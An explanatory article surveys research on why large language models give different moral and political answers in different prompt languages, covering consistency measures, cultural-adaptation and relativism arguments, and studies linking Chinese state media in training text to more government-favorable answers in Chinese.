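# When one language model gives different moral and political answers in different languages

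## How one model can answer the same question differently in two languages

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, work in dozens of languages, and their answers can depend on which one the user writes in. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) gives a moral example. A man's girlfriend of six months, a recovering addict, is pregnant, and his wealthy parents refuse to give her any money unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when given this story in English but took their side when given a standard Chinese translation.

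In the cases covered here, the same model gets the same question, and only the prompt language, the language in which someone asks the question, changes. Some of the resulting differences are easy to classify. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) reports that Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved 95.6% of a set of grade-school maths problems in English and 74.4% of them in Swahili. The model is worse at maths in Swahili; it isn't adapting to Swahili culture. Most moral and political questions have no answer key, so differences in the answers are much harder to interpret.

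### How a multilingual model is made

In pretraining, the first of two broad stages in building a model, the model learns to predict text from a very large body of documents. Hardly any developers publish the mix of languages in those documents, so Takase and Honda estimated it by having each model generate 100,000 stretches of text from an empty prompt and using a program to identify the language of each one. For Llama 2, whose developer Meta did publish the mix, the estimated ranking of languages matched the published ranking fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match). This supports the estimated order of the languages more than the exact percentages.

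| Share of text, % | English | Chinese | Russian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages) | 43.0 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama 2 (Meta; published figures) | 89.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 92.3 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 74.9 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 73.4 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Even the Chinese model seems to have learned mostly from English.

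Takase and Honda found that scores on maths and general-knowledge tests in Japanese rose with the total amount of training, whatever its language, while scores on questions about Japanese culture followed the amount of training on Japanese text. The fit was loose in both cases, but the results suggest that some of what a model learns carries over between languages and some stays tied to the text it came from. What a model learns about political disputes is likely to be of the second kind. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that a prompt in a given language leads the model to use the evidence and framings common in its training text in that language, and that when two countries with different languages are in dispute, the text in each language tends to present that country's side.

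Researchers can also look for this partial sharing inside the model. A model processes text in successive steps called layers, each of which produces a numerical representation of the text so far. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) examined a small Llama model and found that patterns of activity common to nine or more languages were mostly in the early and middle layers, while patterns particular to one language were mostly in the middle and late layers. This fits a simple account in which the early layers turn words into a language-independent representation of their meaning, the middle layers process that representation, and the late layers turn the result back into words.

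This account is probably too simple. Earlier work summarized in *LangFIR* (2026) found that the shared middle of Llama 2 is aligned with English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) retrained models on different mixes of languages and concluded that a shared representation can form without English dominating the mix. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) gives the answer "Everywhere" in its full title. Because the sharing is only partial, changing the language can change an answer's content as well as its wording.

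Post-training then shapes how the model answers, including its tone and what it refuses. Developers first train the model on example answers, then train it toward answers that people prefer, often using a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. Much of this work happens in English. Baluta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, says the human feedback comes predominantly from English speakers but gives no figure.

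Post-training in English also affects how a model performs in other languages. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) trained models only on English examples, and the changes in their Chinese and Japanese test scores correlated with the changes in their English scores. In *CroCo* (2026), training with a single reward model that had learned from English improved results in 10 of 14 European-language test settings for one model and 11 of 14 for another. But the transfer is incomplete. In *Multi-SFT* (2026), seven of nine models did better on multilingual tests when trained on multilingual versions of the example answers than when trained on the English versions.

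These tests measure skill, so they don't show how well a habit of refusing carries over from one language to another. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) put Swiss referendum questions to several models and found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of them in German but 54% in Romansh, which has about 60,000 regular speakers.

A model's answers can differ between languages because of its pretraining text, uneven post-training, or how it reads the question and composes its answer. Li and colleagues tried to separate the effects of reading and composing. They gave nine models moral dilemmas in English or Chinese and told them to write out their reasoning in English or Chinese, testing all four combinations. Changing the language of the reasoning moved the share of condemning verdicts by about 7 percentage points, compared with about 3.5 for changing the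 language of the dilemma.

Changing the story's language flipped about as many individual verdicts as changing the reasoning language, or more, even though its effect on the average was half as large. This is probably because translating the story flips verdicts in both directions, so many of the flips cancel out in the average, while changing the reasoning language pushes more of them the same way. The experiment controls only the reasoning that the model writes down, not its internal computation, and some models often ignored the instruction to reason in English about a Chinese story.

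### Language, country, identity and developer

People who compare answers across languages often change more than the language. For example, someone might ask a model in English whether children with a rural *hukou* (China's household registration) may attend city public schools. Asking the same model in Chinese changes the prompt language. Asking about school enrolment rules in the United States changes the country in question. Adding "I am a migrant worker in Beijing" to the English version changes the user's stated identity, and switching from ChatGPT to DeepSeek changes the developer's country. Any of these four changes might change the answer. Comparing ChatGPT in English with DeepSeek in Chinese changes both the prompt language and the developer's country, so it can't show which one caused a difference in the answers.

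Pan and Xu (2026) varied language and developer separately in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, using 145 political questions. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages was smaller than the difference between models from China and models from elsewhere. In one comparison, *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* holds both language and the developer's country constant by comparing American models with each other in English and Chinese models with each other in Chinese.

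The effect of language can depend on the identity a model is told to adopt. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French, first plainly and then with an instruction to answer as someone with a particular identity, such as a Peronist or a libertarian from Argentina. Qwen 2.5 showed no clear difference between languages when asked plainly, but it did under some of the identities. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) varies the language of a survey separately from the country and profession the model is told to answer for, so its design can separate the effects of language and identity.

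### Random variation and real gaps

A language model may answer the same question differently even when asked twice in the same language. It computes probabilities for each next word and chooses from them, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. A tester who asks once in English and once in Chinese therefore can't tell whether a difference between the answers comes from the language or from chance.

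Suppose someone asks a model "Must adult children support their parents?" 20 times in English and 20 times in Chinese, and gets 11 yeses in English and 9 in Chinese. If they shuffled all 40 answers and split them into two groups of 20, the groups would differ by two or more yeses about three times in four, so these results are no evidence of a language gap. But at these rates, someone who asked once in each language would get two different answers about half the time (0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.505), almost exactly as often as someone who asked twice in English (2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495).

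Suppose instead that the model answers yes 18 times in English and 6 times in Chinese. Shuffling the answers produces a difference that large about once in 4,000 shuffles. The gap between the languages is therefore real, even though the model sometimes answered no in English and sometimes yes in Chinese.

The usual summary figure is cross-lingual consistency, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer in all the languages tested:

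consistency = questions with the same answer in every language ÷ all questions

With repeated asking, one can take the majority answer in each language. Here are three questions, again with invented counts:

| Question | Yes in English (of 20) | Yes in Chinese (of 20) | Same majority answer? | How often shuffling gives a gap this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must adult children support their parents? | 11 | 9 | No | 3 times in 4 |
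| Is it wrong to eat meat? | 18 | 6 | No | 1 in 4,000 |
| May a doctor lie to a dying patient? | 20 | 12 | Yes | 1 in 300 |

Consistency is 33%, or one question in three. But this score counts the question about parents as a disagreement, though chance is enough to explain the difference, and it counts the question about the doctor as an agreement, though the two languages almost certainly differ there. A consistency score is useful but crude, and readers can learn little from it unless the tester also reports how much the answers vary within each language.

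Barmettler applied the measure to votes on 48 Swiss referenda. He gave nine models the official summaries in German, French, Italian and Romansh and told them to vote yes or no. Gemini refused so often in German that he left it out of the analysis. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 voted the same way in all four languages on 47 of the 48 referenda (97.9%). Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, did so on 50%. The Swiss government wrote the texts in all four languages, so the result does not depend on a researcher's translation.

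Two of his choices affect how to read these numbers. He dropped refusals from the comparison, and Mistral refused 42% of the Romansh questions, so its score rests on fewer answers than the number of questions suggests. He also set the temperature to zero, which makes the model pick the most likely word every time. This removes nearly all random variation, but it makes a model that favors an answer 51 to 49 look as firm as one that favors it 99 to 1. A high consistency score doesn't show that the answers are sensible, since a model that voted no on everything would score 100%. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, partly fit this pattern, voting no on 45 of the 48 questions in German and reaching a consistency of 83.3%.

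Baluta ran each of twelve prompts three times in each of six languages on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the temperature at its default of 1. For one prompt with an ambiguous reference, the model did not choose an interpretation in any of the three German runs, but in Spanish it chose one without comment. A pattern that repeats in every run is better evidence than a single pair of answers, though three runs is still very few.

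### The 2023 study of GPT-3.5

Zhou and Zhang made an early systematic comparison in *Red AI?* (2023). They wrote 533 questions, about half on China and half on the United States, drawing mainly on the reports in which each government criticizes the other's human-rights record. They put each question to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 once in English and once in simplified Chinese, and added 184 natural-science questions as a baseline. Then they judged by hand whether the two answers to each question agreed.

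GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers agreed on 85.3% of the science questions, 83.1% of those on the United States and 72.6% of those on China. On the *hukou* question, it answered in Chinese that rural children have equal rights to schooling in the city, but in English that the *hukou* system keeps them out. Asked whether the Chinese government can represent the will of its people, it answered yes in Chinese but called this unlikely in English.

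Nearly 15% of the answer pairs disagreed on the baseline science questions, where politics presumably plays no part, so some of the 27.4% disagreement on China is probably ordinary error. Zhou and Zhang asked each question only once per language, at temperature zero, so they had no direct measure of variation between runs. But ordinary error doesn't explain the direction of the disagreement. In 58 of the 73 inconsistent pairs about China, the Chinese answer gave the better picture of the country, whereas the English answer gave the better picture of the United States in only 22 of the 45 inconsistent pairs about that country. Answers in the two languages were equally negative in tone about American problems, but on Chinese problems the English answers were far more negative.

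Zhou and Zhang suspected that Chinese censorship of the training text and the "China threat" rhetoric common in American politics together caused the gap. Their experiment varied the prompt language but did not test either cause. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis on GPT-4, but OpenAI has since replaced both models, so the percentages describe older systems. Barmettler reports 97.9% for GPT-5.4, but that figure concerns Swiss votes in four European languages, so it doesn't show whether the gap on China has closed.

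There are four main views of these differences. One is that the model adapts to culture, answering each community of speakers according to that community's norms, as a well-informed person might. Another is that the training text carries state censorship and propaganda into the answers. In support of this view, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* that commercial models were more positive about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. A third view is that the answers are incoherent because the model has no settled position, and the language of the question tips it one way or the other for no good reason. The fourth is that many of the differences come from translation and wording in the tests. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) accordingly treats language primarily as a factor in the measurement.

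## The view that the differences are cultural adaptation

People who defend these differences as adaptation start from the fact that communities disagree about basic moral questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) describes the philosopher David Wong's contrast between a relationship-centered morality, which stresses the goods of family and community, and a rights-centered morality, which stresses individual freedom. In the paternity-test story, parents who guard the family's money can seem prudent under the first morality and bullying under the second. Someone who tells the story in Chinese is more likely than someone who tells it in English to live among people who hold something like the relationship-centered view. The defenders argue that a model should take this into account, as a good adviser would.

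They add that no single answer would be neutral, because a model that gave everyone the same answer would have to draw it from its training text, which is mostly English. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, review earlier work and report a consistent skew toward the values of English-speaking Western countries, with some evidence that even Chinese-developed models lean toward American values. Image generators seem to have a similar default. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) tested six and found that prompts naming no country generally produced pictures whose values were closer to those in the pictures for the United States than to those in the pictures for China. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, warn that values embedded in models may add to the dominance of certain cultures.

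Some researchers therefore see the prompt language as a way to bring a model closer to a culture. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) lists it as one of three ways, along with pretraining the model for that culture and telling it which culture to answer for.

Language is an imprecise guide to a user's culture. In MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), the researcher Lu Doris Zhang points out that many people in Singapore and Malaysia use English, though their societies are fairly collectivist and most English training text comes from individualist ones. A Singaporean who writes to a model in English may get answers that reflect American values, because the model adapts to the language.

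### Three reasons why both answers might be right

Suppose someone asks a model whether adult children must support their parents, and it says yes in Chinese and no in English. Moral relativism, value pluralism and one kind of moral realism each allow both answers to be right, but for different reasons and in different cases.

Moral relativists think that moral judgments are true or false only relative to the standards of a society or person. Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, separates three versions. In the first, two people can be under different moral demands with no deeper shared demand to explain the difference, so a daughter in Chengdu might have a duty that a daughter in Chicago lacks. In the second, moral judgments implicitly refer to some set of standards, much as "George is tall" means tall for a man or for a basketball player. The Chinese "yes" and the English "no"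 then don't contradict each other, because they refer to different standards. In the third, the two judgments do conflict, but each is fully correct for the person who makes it.

The third version seems to make the same claim both true and false, which would be a contradiction. The usual reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is that moral claims are true or false only relative to a society's moral code, so a claim can consistently be true relative to one society's code and false relative to another's.

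Harman requires that neither judgment rest on a mistake about the facts or on bad reasoning. Whether children with a rural *hukou* can attend city schools is a largely factual question, so moral relativism can't justify GPT-3.5's two answers to it. Relativists also needn't accept every moral code. In *Moral relativism* (1998), Wong defines the metaethical form of relativism as the doctrine that there is no single true or most justified morality. But he has also written about constraints that all adequate moralities would have to meet, and an answer that broke those constraints would be wrong in any language.

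Relativists also have to say whose standards count. Some use the standards of the person judged, and others use those of the person judging. In the paternity-test story, the parents are the same people in both versions, so on the first approach translating the story shouldn't change the verdict, unless the language is a clue to where they live. The second approach fits better, but only if the model judges on behalf of the user's community, which relativism itself doesn't assume. It also isn't clear which community that would be. A Mandarin speaker could be a Catholic in Taipei or a student in Toronto, and according to the encyclopedia entry, people belong to many groups at once, such as religious, national and ethnic ones, whose values can clash.

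Value pluralists think there are several real values that can conflict, and that there may be more than one reasonable way to rank them. *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language* (Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2024) describes the view that different people or cultures rank these values differently and so resolve a dilemma in different ways, each of them ethically sound. For example, caring for one's parents and living one's own life both matter, and a reasonable person could put either first.

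Pluralism doesn't require truth to be relative. On Harman's third version of relativism, the judgment that is correct for the Chinese speaker would be incorrect for the English speaker to make, whereas a pluralist can say that either speaker may reasonably adopt either ranking. Pluralism therefore supports adaptation only weakly. It permits a model to give different answers in Chinese and English, but also to give the same answer in every language, or to lay out both rankings and let the user choose.

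Moral realists think that some moral judgments are true whatever any society or person thinks, but they can still accept that people in different places ought to do different things. In Harman's example, people ought to drive on the left in England and on the right in France because the same principle, to follow local law and custom, applies in both. He adds that differences in customs about family responsibility may work the same way. Perhaps everyone has a duty not to let their parents fall into need. That duty may require sending money every month where there is no adequate pension, but it may require no money where the state provides well.

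A strict opponent of relativism can accept this argument, which makes it the least controversial of the three. It also covers the fewest cases. The prompt language is only a clue to the user's circumstances, so once a user says that she lives in Toronto and that her parents have a good pension, her choice of English or Chinese shouldn't matter. If the model still gives her different answers in the two languages, anyone defending the difference has to appeal to relativism or pluralism.

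### Evidence from Chinese and English

The best-known evidence for adaptation comes from Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (*Nature Human Behaviour*). They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, on two tendencies that psychologists have found to differ between Americans and Chinese. These were social orientation, which is how far people put the group ahead of themselves, and cognitive style, which is how far they judge by context rather than by formal logic and fixed traits. They ran each measure 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese, resetting the model each time, according to *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026).

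In one task, both models chose pairs of circles to represent how close a person is to family members or colleagues, and they chose pairs with more overlap in Chinese. In Chinese, they also attributed people's behavior more to the situation and less to personality. They were also more likely to reject a logically valid argument with an absurd conclusion (everything made of plants is healthy, cigarettes are made of plants, so cigarettes are healthy), and they rated change as more likely, for instance that two kindergarteners who fight would become lovers as adults. These differences match those psychologists report between Chinese and American people.

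The differences carried over to practical advice. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* reports that when researchers asked GPT to help choose an insurance slogan, in Chinese it leaned toward one about the family's future, and in English toward one about the customer's own peace of mind. Telling the model in English that it was an average person born and living in China moved its answers close to those it gave in Chinese. This is probably the study's best support for adaptation, because it suggests that writing in Chinese has much the same effect as stating a Chinese identity.

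Zhang and Lu told Dolan that the effects were "medium to large by behavioral science standards." Psychologists often measure such effects with Cohen's *d*:

*d* = difference between the two averages ÷ typical spread of the answers

By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. These labels are hard to apply to a language model. *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs* (Sun and Wang, 2025) lists the temperature in Lu and colleagues' study as zero. If that is right, the answers barely varied between runs, and a tiny difference could produce a large *d*. For example, averages of 5.0 and 5.1 on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.1, give a *d* of 1. Asking the same question 100 times also gives little evidence of how the model would answer other questions, and Sun and Wang count only 4 to 12 questions in most of the tasks.

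Sun and Wang then tried to replicate the results with eight newer models, four American and four Chinese, using 30 to 60 questions per main experiment, and found almost no overall effect of language. In one experiment, the models estimated the likelihood that a situation would improve, from 0 to 1. Changing the language moved the average estimate by 0.005 (*d* = 0.045), while a reminder that people often grow and change moved it by 0.165 (*d* of about 2.1). On the causes of behavior, Qwen gave clearly higher ratings in Chinese (*d* = 0.54), but GPT-4.1 and ERNIE 4.5 gave slightly lower ones. On the logic puzzles, language made no significant difference for any model.

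This replication is weaker evidence against adaptation than it looks. Lu and colleagues had not released their test questions, so Sun and Wang had to write their own. Their sample prompt included an instruction not to make assumptions about unstated details such as cultural background, which discourages the inference that adaptation requires. In the experiment on the causes of behavior, Sun and Wang told the models to respond as an average Chinese person. Lu and colleagues had already found that an instruction like this brings the English answers close to the Chinese ones, so it should have removed most of the gap between the two languages. The effect may also have shrunk in newer models, but this experiment can't show that.

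Hu and colleagues ran a test without that problem. They gave GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 eight tasks in both languages, running each combination 100 times at a temperature of 1. They used related image generators for the drawing tasks. The effect of language matched the human pattern in 8 of 18 comparisons. These included both measures of how the models explain behavior, which gives this part of Lu and colleagues' result some independent support. But other results were the opposite of the human pattern. For example, East Asians tend to mention more background detail than Americans when they describe a scene, whereas the models mentioned more in English. Hu and colleagues conclude that the prompt language doesn't trigger a stable cultural shift.

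The image generators in *Whose Values Are Generated?* responded even less to language. Switching from English to Chinese changed each of the six value scores by at most 0.09 on average. Naming China in an English prompt raised the score for acceptance of unequal power by 0.31 and lowered the score for individualism by 0.22. These studies suggest that language shifts some answers in the expected direction in some models, but is a much weaker and less reliable cue than naming the country.

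### An earlier test with moral dilemmas

Most of Lu and colleagues' tasks measure habits of thought. Agarwal and colleagues had earlier tested GPT-4, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Llama 2 directly on moral dilemmas, in English and six other languages. The models are now obsolete, but the study's design is still useful as a way to distinguish a difference in values from a difference in ability.

The researchers first asked for a verdict on each of four dilemmas without giving any guidance. They asked 30 times per language and varied the order of the options. On one dilemma, about a man named Rajesh, GPT-4 gave the same verdict every time in English, but in most of the other languages it gave the opposite verdict more often than not. Some of those majorities were small, at 63% in Russian and 57% in Swahili.

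They then told the models which value to put first, for example loyalty to a friend over professional impartiality, and checked whether the models gave the verdict that value implied. If a model understands a dilemma equally well in every language and only its cultural defaults differ, it should be able to set those defaults aside when told to. GPT-4 gave the right verdict 93% of the time in English and 88% in Spanish, but only 70% in Chinese and 63% in Hindi. The lower scores in Chinese and Hindi look more like weaker reasoning than a different culture, though strong enough values in Hindi could also keep a model from following the instruction.

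Agarwal and colleagues were unsure whether the differences came from culture or ability. The models' tendency to stick to their own verdict against instructions was similar in English and Spanish, and similar in Chinese and Hindi, which they saw as a possible sign of culture. But GPT-4 was also most accurate in English and Spanish and least accurate in Chinese and Hindi, so differences in ability could produce the same pairs.

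### Are models like bilingual people?

Bilingual people can also answer moral questions differently in their two languages, which might seem to show that such differences are normal. The best-known case is the foreign-language effect. Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, found that people made substantially more utilitarian choices when they faced moral dilemmas in a foreign language. In the footbridge dilemma, for example, they were more willing to push a bystander to his death when that was the only way to save five others.

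Costa and colleagues explain this by saying that a foreign language provokes a weaker emotional response, so the horror of pushing someone counts for less. This explanation doesn't involve taking on another culture's values. If it is right, a Chinese speaker answering in English and an English speaker answering in Chinese should both become more willing to push. If they were adapting to culture, each should move toward the other's usual answer.

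Psychologists disagree about the emotional explanation. *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* (Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian, 2015) compared the footbridge dilemma with the trolley dilemma, in which diverting a runaway trolley would kill one person but save five. Using a foreign language dulled emotions in both dilemmas but changed choices only in the footbridge one, and the dulling didn't account for the change. Geipel and her colleagues propose that people have less access to social and moral norms in a foreign language. That would be even less like adaptation, because people would lose some access to one set of norms without adopting another.

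Other studies also suggest that people's answers depend on their relationship to the language. *Moral Judgement in Early Bilinguals* (2018) reports that responses to dilemmas depend on which language is dominant, even among people who learned both languages early. *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological* (2024) reports a similar shift away from rules such as "do not kill" when people use a regional language, which usually belongs to their own community. The effect is also small. A meta-analysis discussed in *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) found it only in dilemmas that involve direct contact with the victim, and even there it fell below the usual threshold for a small effect.

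A model has no emotions that would obviously play the same role. The closest parallel to a foreign language would be one in which the model has had little training. A model with a foreign-language effect should shift its answers in the same direction in Hindi and in Swahili, whatever speakers of those languages believe, and that shift would be a weakness in the model.

Cultural frame switching is a better comparison. Psychologists use this term for the way people who know two cultures can think and respond more in line with one of them when something, such as a language, brings it to mind. A model's training text comes from many cultures, so a Chinese prompt might bring out patterns from Chinese text in a similar way. Lu and colleagues' results look like this, although Zhang and Lu say they don't think AI possesses culture as humans do. Hu and colleagues' results mostly don't, since a person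 who switched frames would presumably not become more East Asian in one task and more American in the next.

Even if a model does switch frames, this wouldn't make its answers appropriate. An adviser adapts an answer because the listener's circumstances or values bear on the question. A bilingual person's answers, however, may shift without any thought about who is listening, and a model's could too.

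### What adaptation predicts

If the differences are cultural adaptation, a model's answers in a language should be closer to the views of the people who speak it than its answers in other languages are. Researchers can test this against opinion surveys. Answers can shift in the expected direction and still fail the test by shifting too far. Suppose that 70% of Chinese speakers and 40% of English speakers think adult children must support their parents, and that a model says yes 60% of the time in English and 100% of the time in Chinese. Its Chinese answers are 30 points from the views of Chinese speakers, while its English answers are only 10 points from those same views, which would look more like a stereotype than an adaptation.

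The gap between languages should also shrink when users say where they live, because the language then adds little information about them. And there should be hardly any gap on questions of fact.

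## The view that the differences carry state censorship and propaganda

Some critics think a model'sChinese answers on political subjects reflect the views of the Chinese government rather than those of Chinese speakers. A government that controls the press can shape the text a model learns from by filling newspapers and websites with its own text and deleting what its critics write. The model then repeats official positions in the country's language without naming their source. Waight and colleagues compare this to laundering. Someone who reads an opinion in a state newspaper can guess where it comes from, but the same opinion from ChatGPT looks like a neutral summary.

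A government can influence a model's answers in this way without having any power over its developer. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, but both need large amounts of Chinese text, and much of the text on Chinese politics comes from a press that the state controls. (The controls that Chinese developers build into their own models are a separate matter.) State outlets also tend to be free to read, while many independent newspapers charge readers or try to keep their articles out of training data. FDD (2026), an advocacy think tank in Washington, says that chatbots searching the web often link to state media for a similar reason, because the major Western outlets are behind paywalls.

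Waight and colleagues tested the argument in six studies, five of them on China and one on 37 other countries.

### Chinese state news in the training text

The first study looked for state-coordinated media, which is news text that a government has scripted or selected, whether or not readers can tell. The team had two collections of it. One held 530,694 articles from party and commercial newspapers, published from 2012 to 2022, that earlier research had traced to central government scripts. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the official doctrine of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

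The researchers compared these articles with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl. They measured how many five-word sequences two documents had in common. If no sequence repeats within a document, the measure is:

similarity = shared sequences ÷ √(sequences in the first document × sequences in the second)

The threshold for a match was a similarity of 0.2, which two documents of 500 sequences each reach if they share 100. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above the threshold. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

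About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese text, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about soccer and the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Waight and colleagues note that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. This somewhat understates Wikipedia's presence, because they counted its pages by web address but counted state news by copied text, wherever it appeared. When they counted Wikipedia by copied text too, the ratio was still 12 to 1.

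Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites. UC San Diego, where two of the researchers work, says official phrasing recirculates through newspapers, apps and reposts until it appears on ordinary web pages. A developer therefore couldn't remove most of it by blocking government sites.

The 1.64% is a share of documents rather than words, and most matching documents copied only some passages. Many were web pages that mixed several unrelated items. But the two collections cover only part of what the Chinese state writes or controls. The match rate was higher when the team used articles from the state news agency Xinhua and transcripts of the state broadcaster's evening news. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, searched Common Crawl for 326 websites known to follow Chinese censorship rules and found text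 from 325 of them.

A public dataset can't show what OpenAI or Anthropic trained on, since neither publishes its training text and either could have filtered out state news. The second study therefore tested what their models had memorized. Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state collections and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five models the first ten words of each phrase and asked for the rest. They counted an ending as memorized if fewer than 40% of the characters had to change to match the real one.

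The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary ones. They probably weren't just guessing the ends of stock phrases they had never seen, because the researchers estimated that the state phrases were harder to predict than the ordinary ones. This is good evidence that the state phrases were in the training text, but it doesn't show that they changed the models' opinions. Some of the phrases may also have come from foreign newspapers quoting Chinese newspapers.

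### Training a model on scripted news

In the third study, Waight and colleagues tested whether state news changes a model's answers. Nobody outside the companies can train a commercial model with and without state news, so the researchers used a small version of Llama 2, which had been trained on very little Chinese. They further pretrained separate copies on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One copy got scripted news. Another got news that the state controlled but had not scripted, on similar topics and from the same years. A third got general web text without the documents that matched state media. All the copies then got the same post-training in English.

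The researchers asked each copy 144 questions about China, and GPT-4o judged whether its answer was more favorable to the Chinese government than the answer of the model without the extra pretraining. A score of 50% would mean no change. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the score for questions in Chinese was almost 80%. The other two kinds of text also raised it, but by less. The paper gives the answers to one question as an illustration:

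| Extra pretraining | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" (asked in Chinese) |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| General web text | Yes, with a government led by the Communist Party |
| State-controlled but unscripted news | No, a socialist state with a hybrid political system |
| Scripted news | No, a democratic country whose system fully reflects "people's democracy" |

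The two kinds of news covered similar topics, so the gap between them probably comes from the government's wording and slant. But the general web text also made the answers more favorable, even without the matching documents. Part of the gap between Chinese and English may therefore come from what Chinese speakers write for themselves, or from state influence too indirect for text matching to detect.

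The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of a given amount of state news. The model was trained on the Chinese documents last, and recent training text tends to affect a model more than earlier text. In a commercial model, the same articles would be mixed in with the rest of the training data.

Pretraining on scripted news in simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, also made answers more favorable to China's government in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and to a lesser extent in Korean. Traditional Chinese shares the most tokens (the pieces into which a model splits text) with simplified Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean. English shares hardly any, and the effect was weaker in English. If commercial models have learned from the same kind of text, they should be more favorable to China's government in Chinese than in English.

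### Chinese and English answers from commercial models

The fourth study tested this prediction, first with human judges. The team asked GPT-3.5 questions about political leaders, institutions and systems in both languages, then translated the answers so that each pair was in one language. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which answer came from which prompt language, chose the answer in each pair that reflected more positively on its subject. For the 70 questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time on average. For 191 questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, which is no different from chance.

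This result agrees with Zhou and Zhang's 2023 finding, but the design is stronger because the judges did not know the prompt language. The questions about other subjects also rule out two simple explanations, that GPT-3.5 is more polite in Chinese or that translation makes its Chinese answers sound warmer, because either should have affected all the questions.

The researchers then used language models as judges so they could test more systems on 828 questions about six countries. The answer in Chinese was more favorable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus, and in 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for the newer GPT-4o. If the difference between languages came from the models' poor Chinese, it should have been smaller in the more capable models. A model from each company judged that company's answers, which could have biased the results, but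 correcting them with a sample of human judgments changed them little.

These percentages measure how often the Chinese answer was more favorable, not by how much. A model whose Chinese answers were always slightly more favorable would score 100%.

Answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear difference between the languages, but several models were more favorable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese. National pride doesn't explain that, though Chinese speakers may think better of those two countries than English speakers do.

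Because researchers' questions can be artificial, the fifth study used questions that people had asked ChatGPT or posted online. All of them mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. 822 came from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 came from two Chinese question-and-answer websites. All four models were again more favorable in Chinese.

Waight and colleagues also sampled political queries that people sent to ChatGPT in Chinese. In half of them, the user wanted text for a school essay or a work task, and in 30% the user wanted information or an opinion. Someone writing an essay for a school in China may well want the official line, so a favorable answer to that request isn't clearly a fault. It is more of a problem when the user wants to know what happened.

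### Press freedom in 37 countries

If control of the press is the cause, the same pattern should appear in other countries that control the press. The sixth study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, so that one country's press supplies much of the text in that language. This criterion excludes languages such as Arabic and Spanish, whose speakers are spread over many countries. The researchers asked about 134 questions on each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

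In countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language were more often more favorable than those in English. In the freest countries, the two Claude models showed almost no difference between the languages, and the GPT models' answers were somewhat less favorable in the national language.

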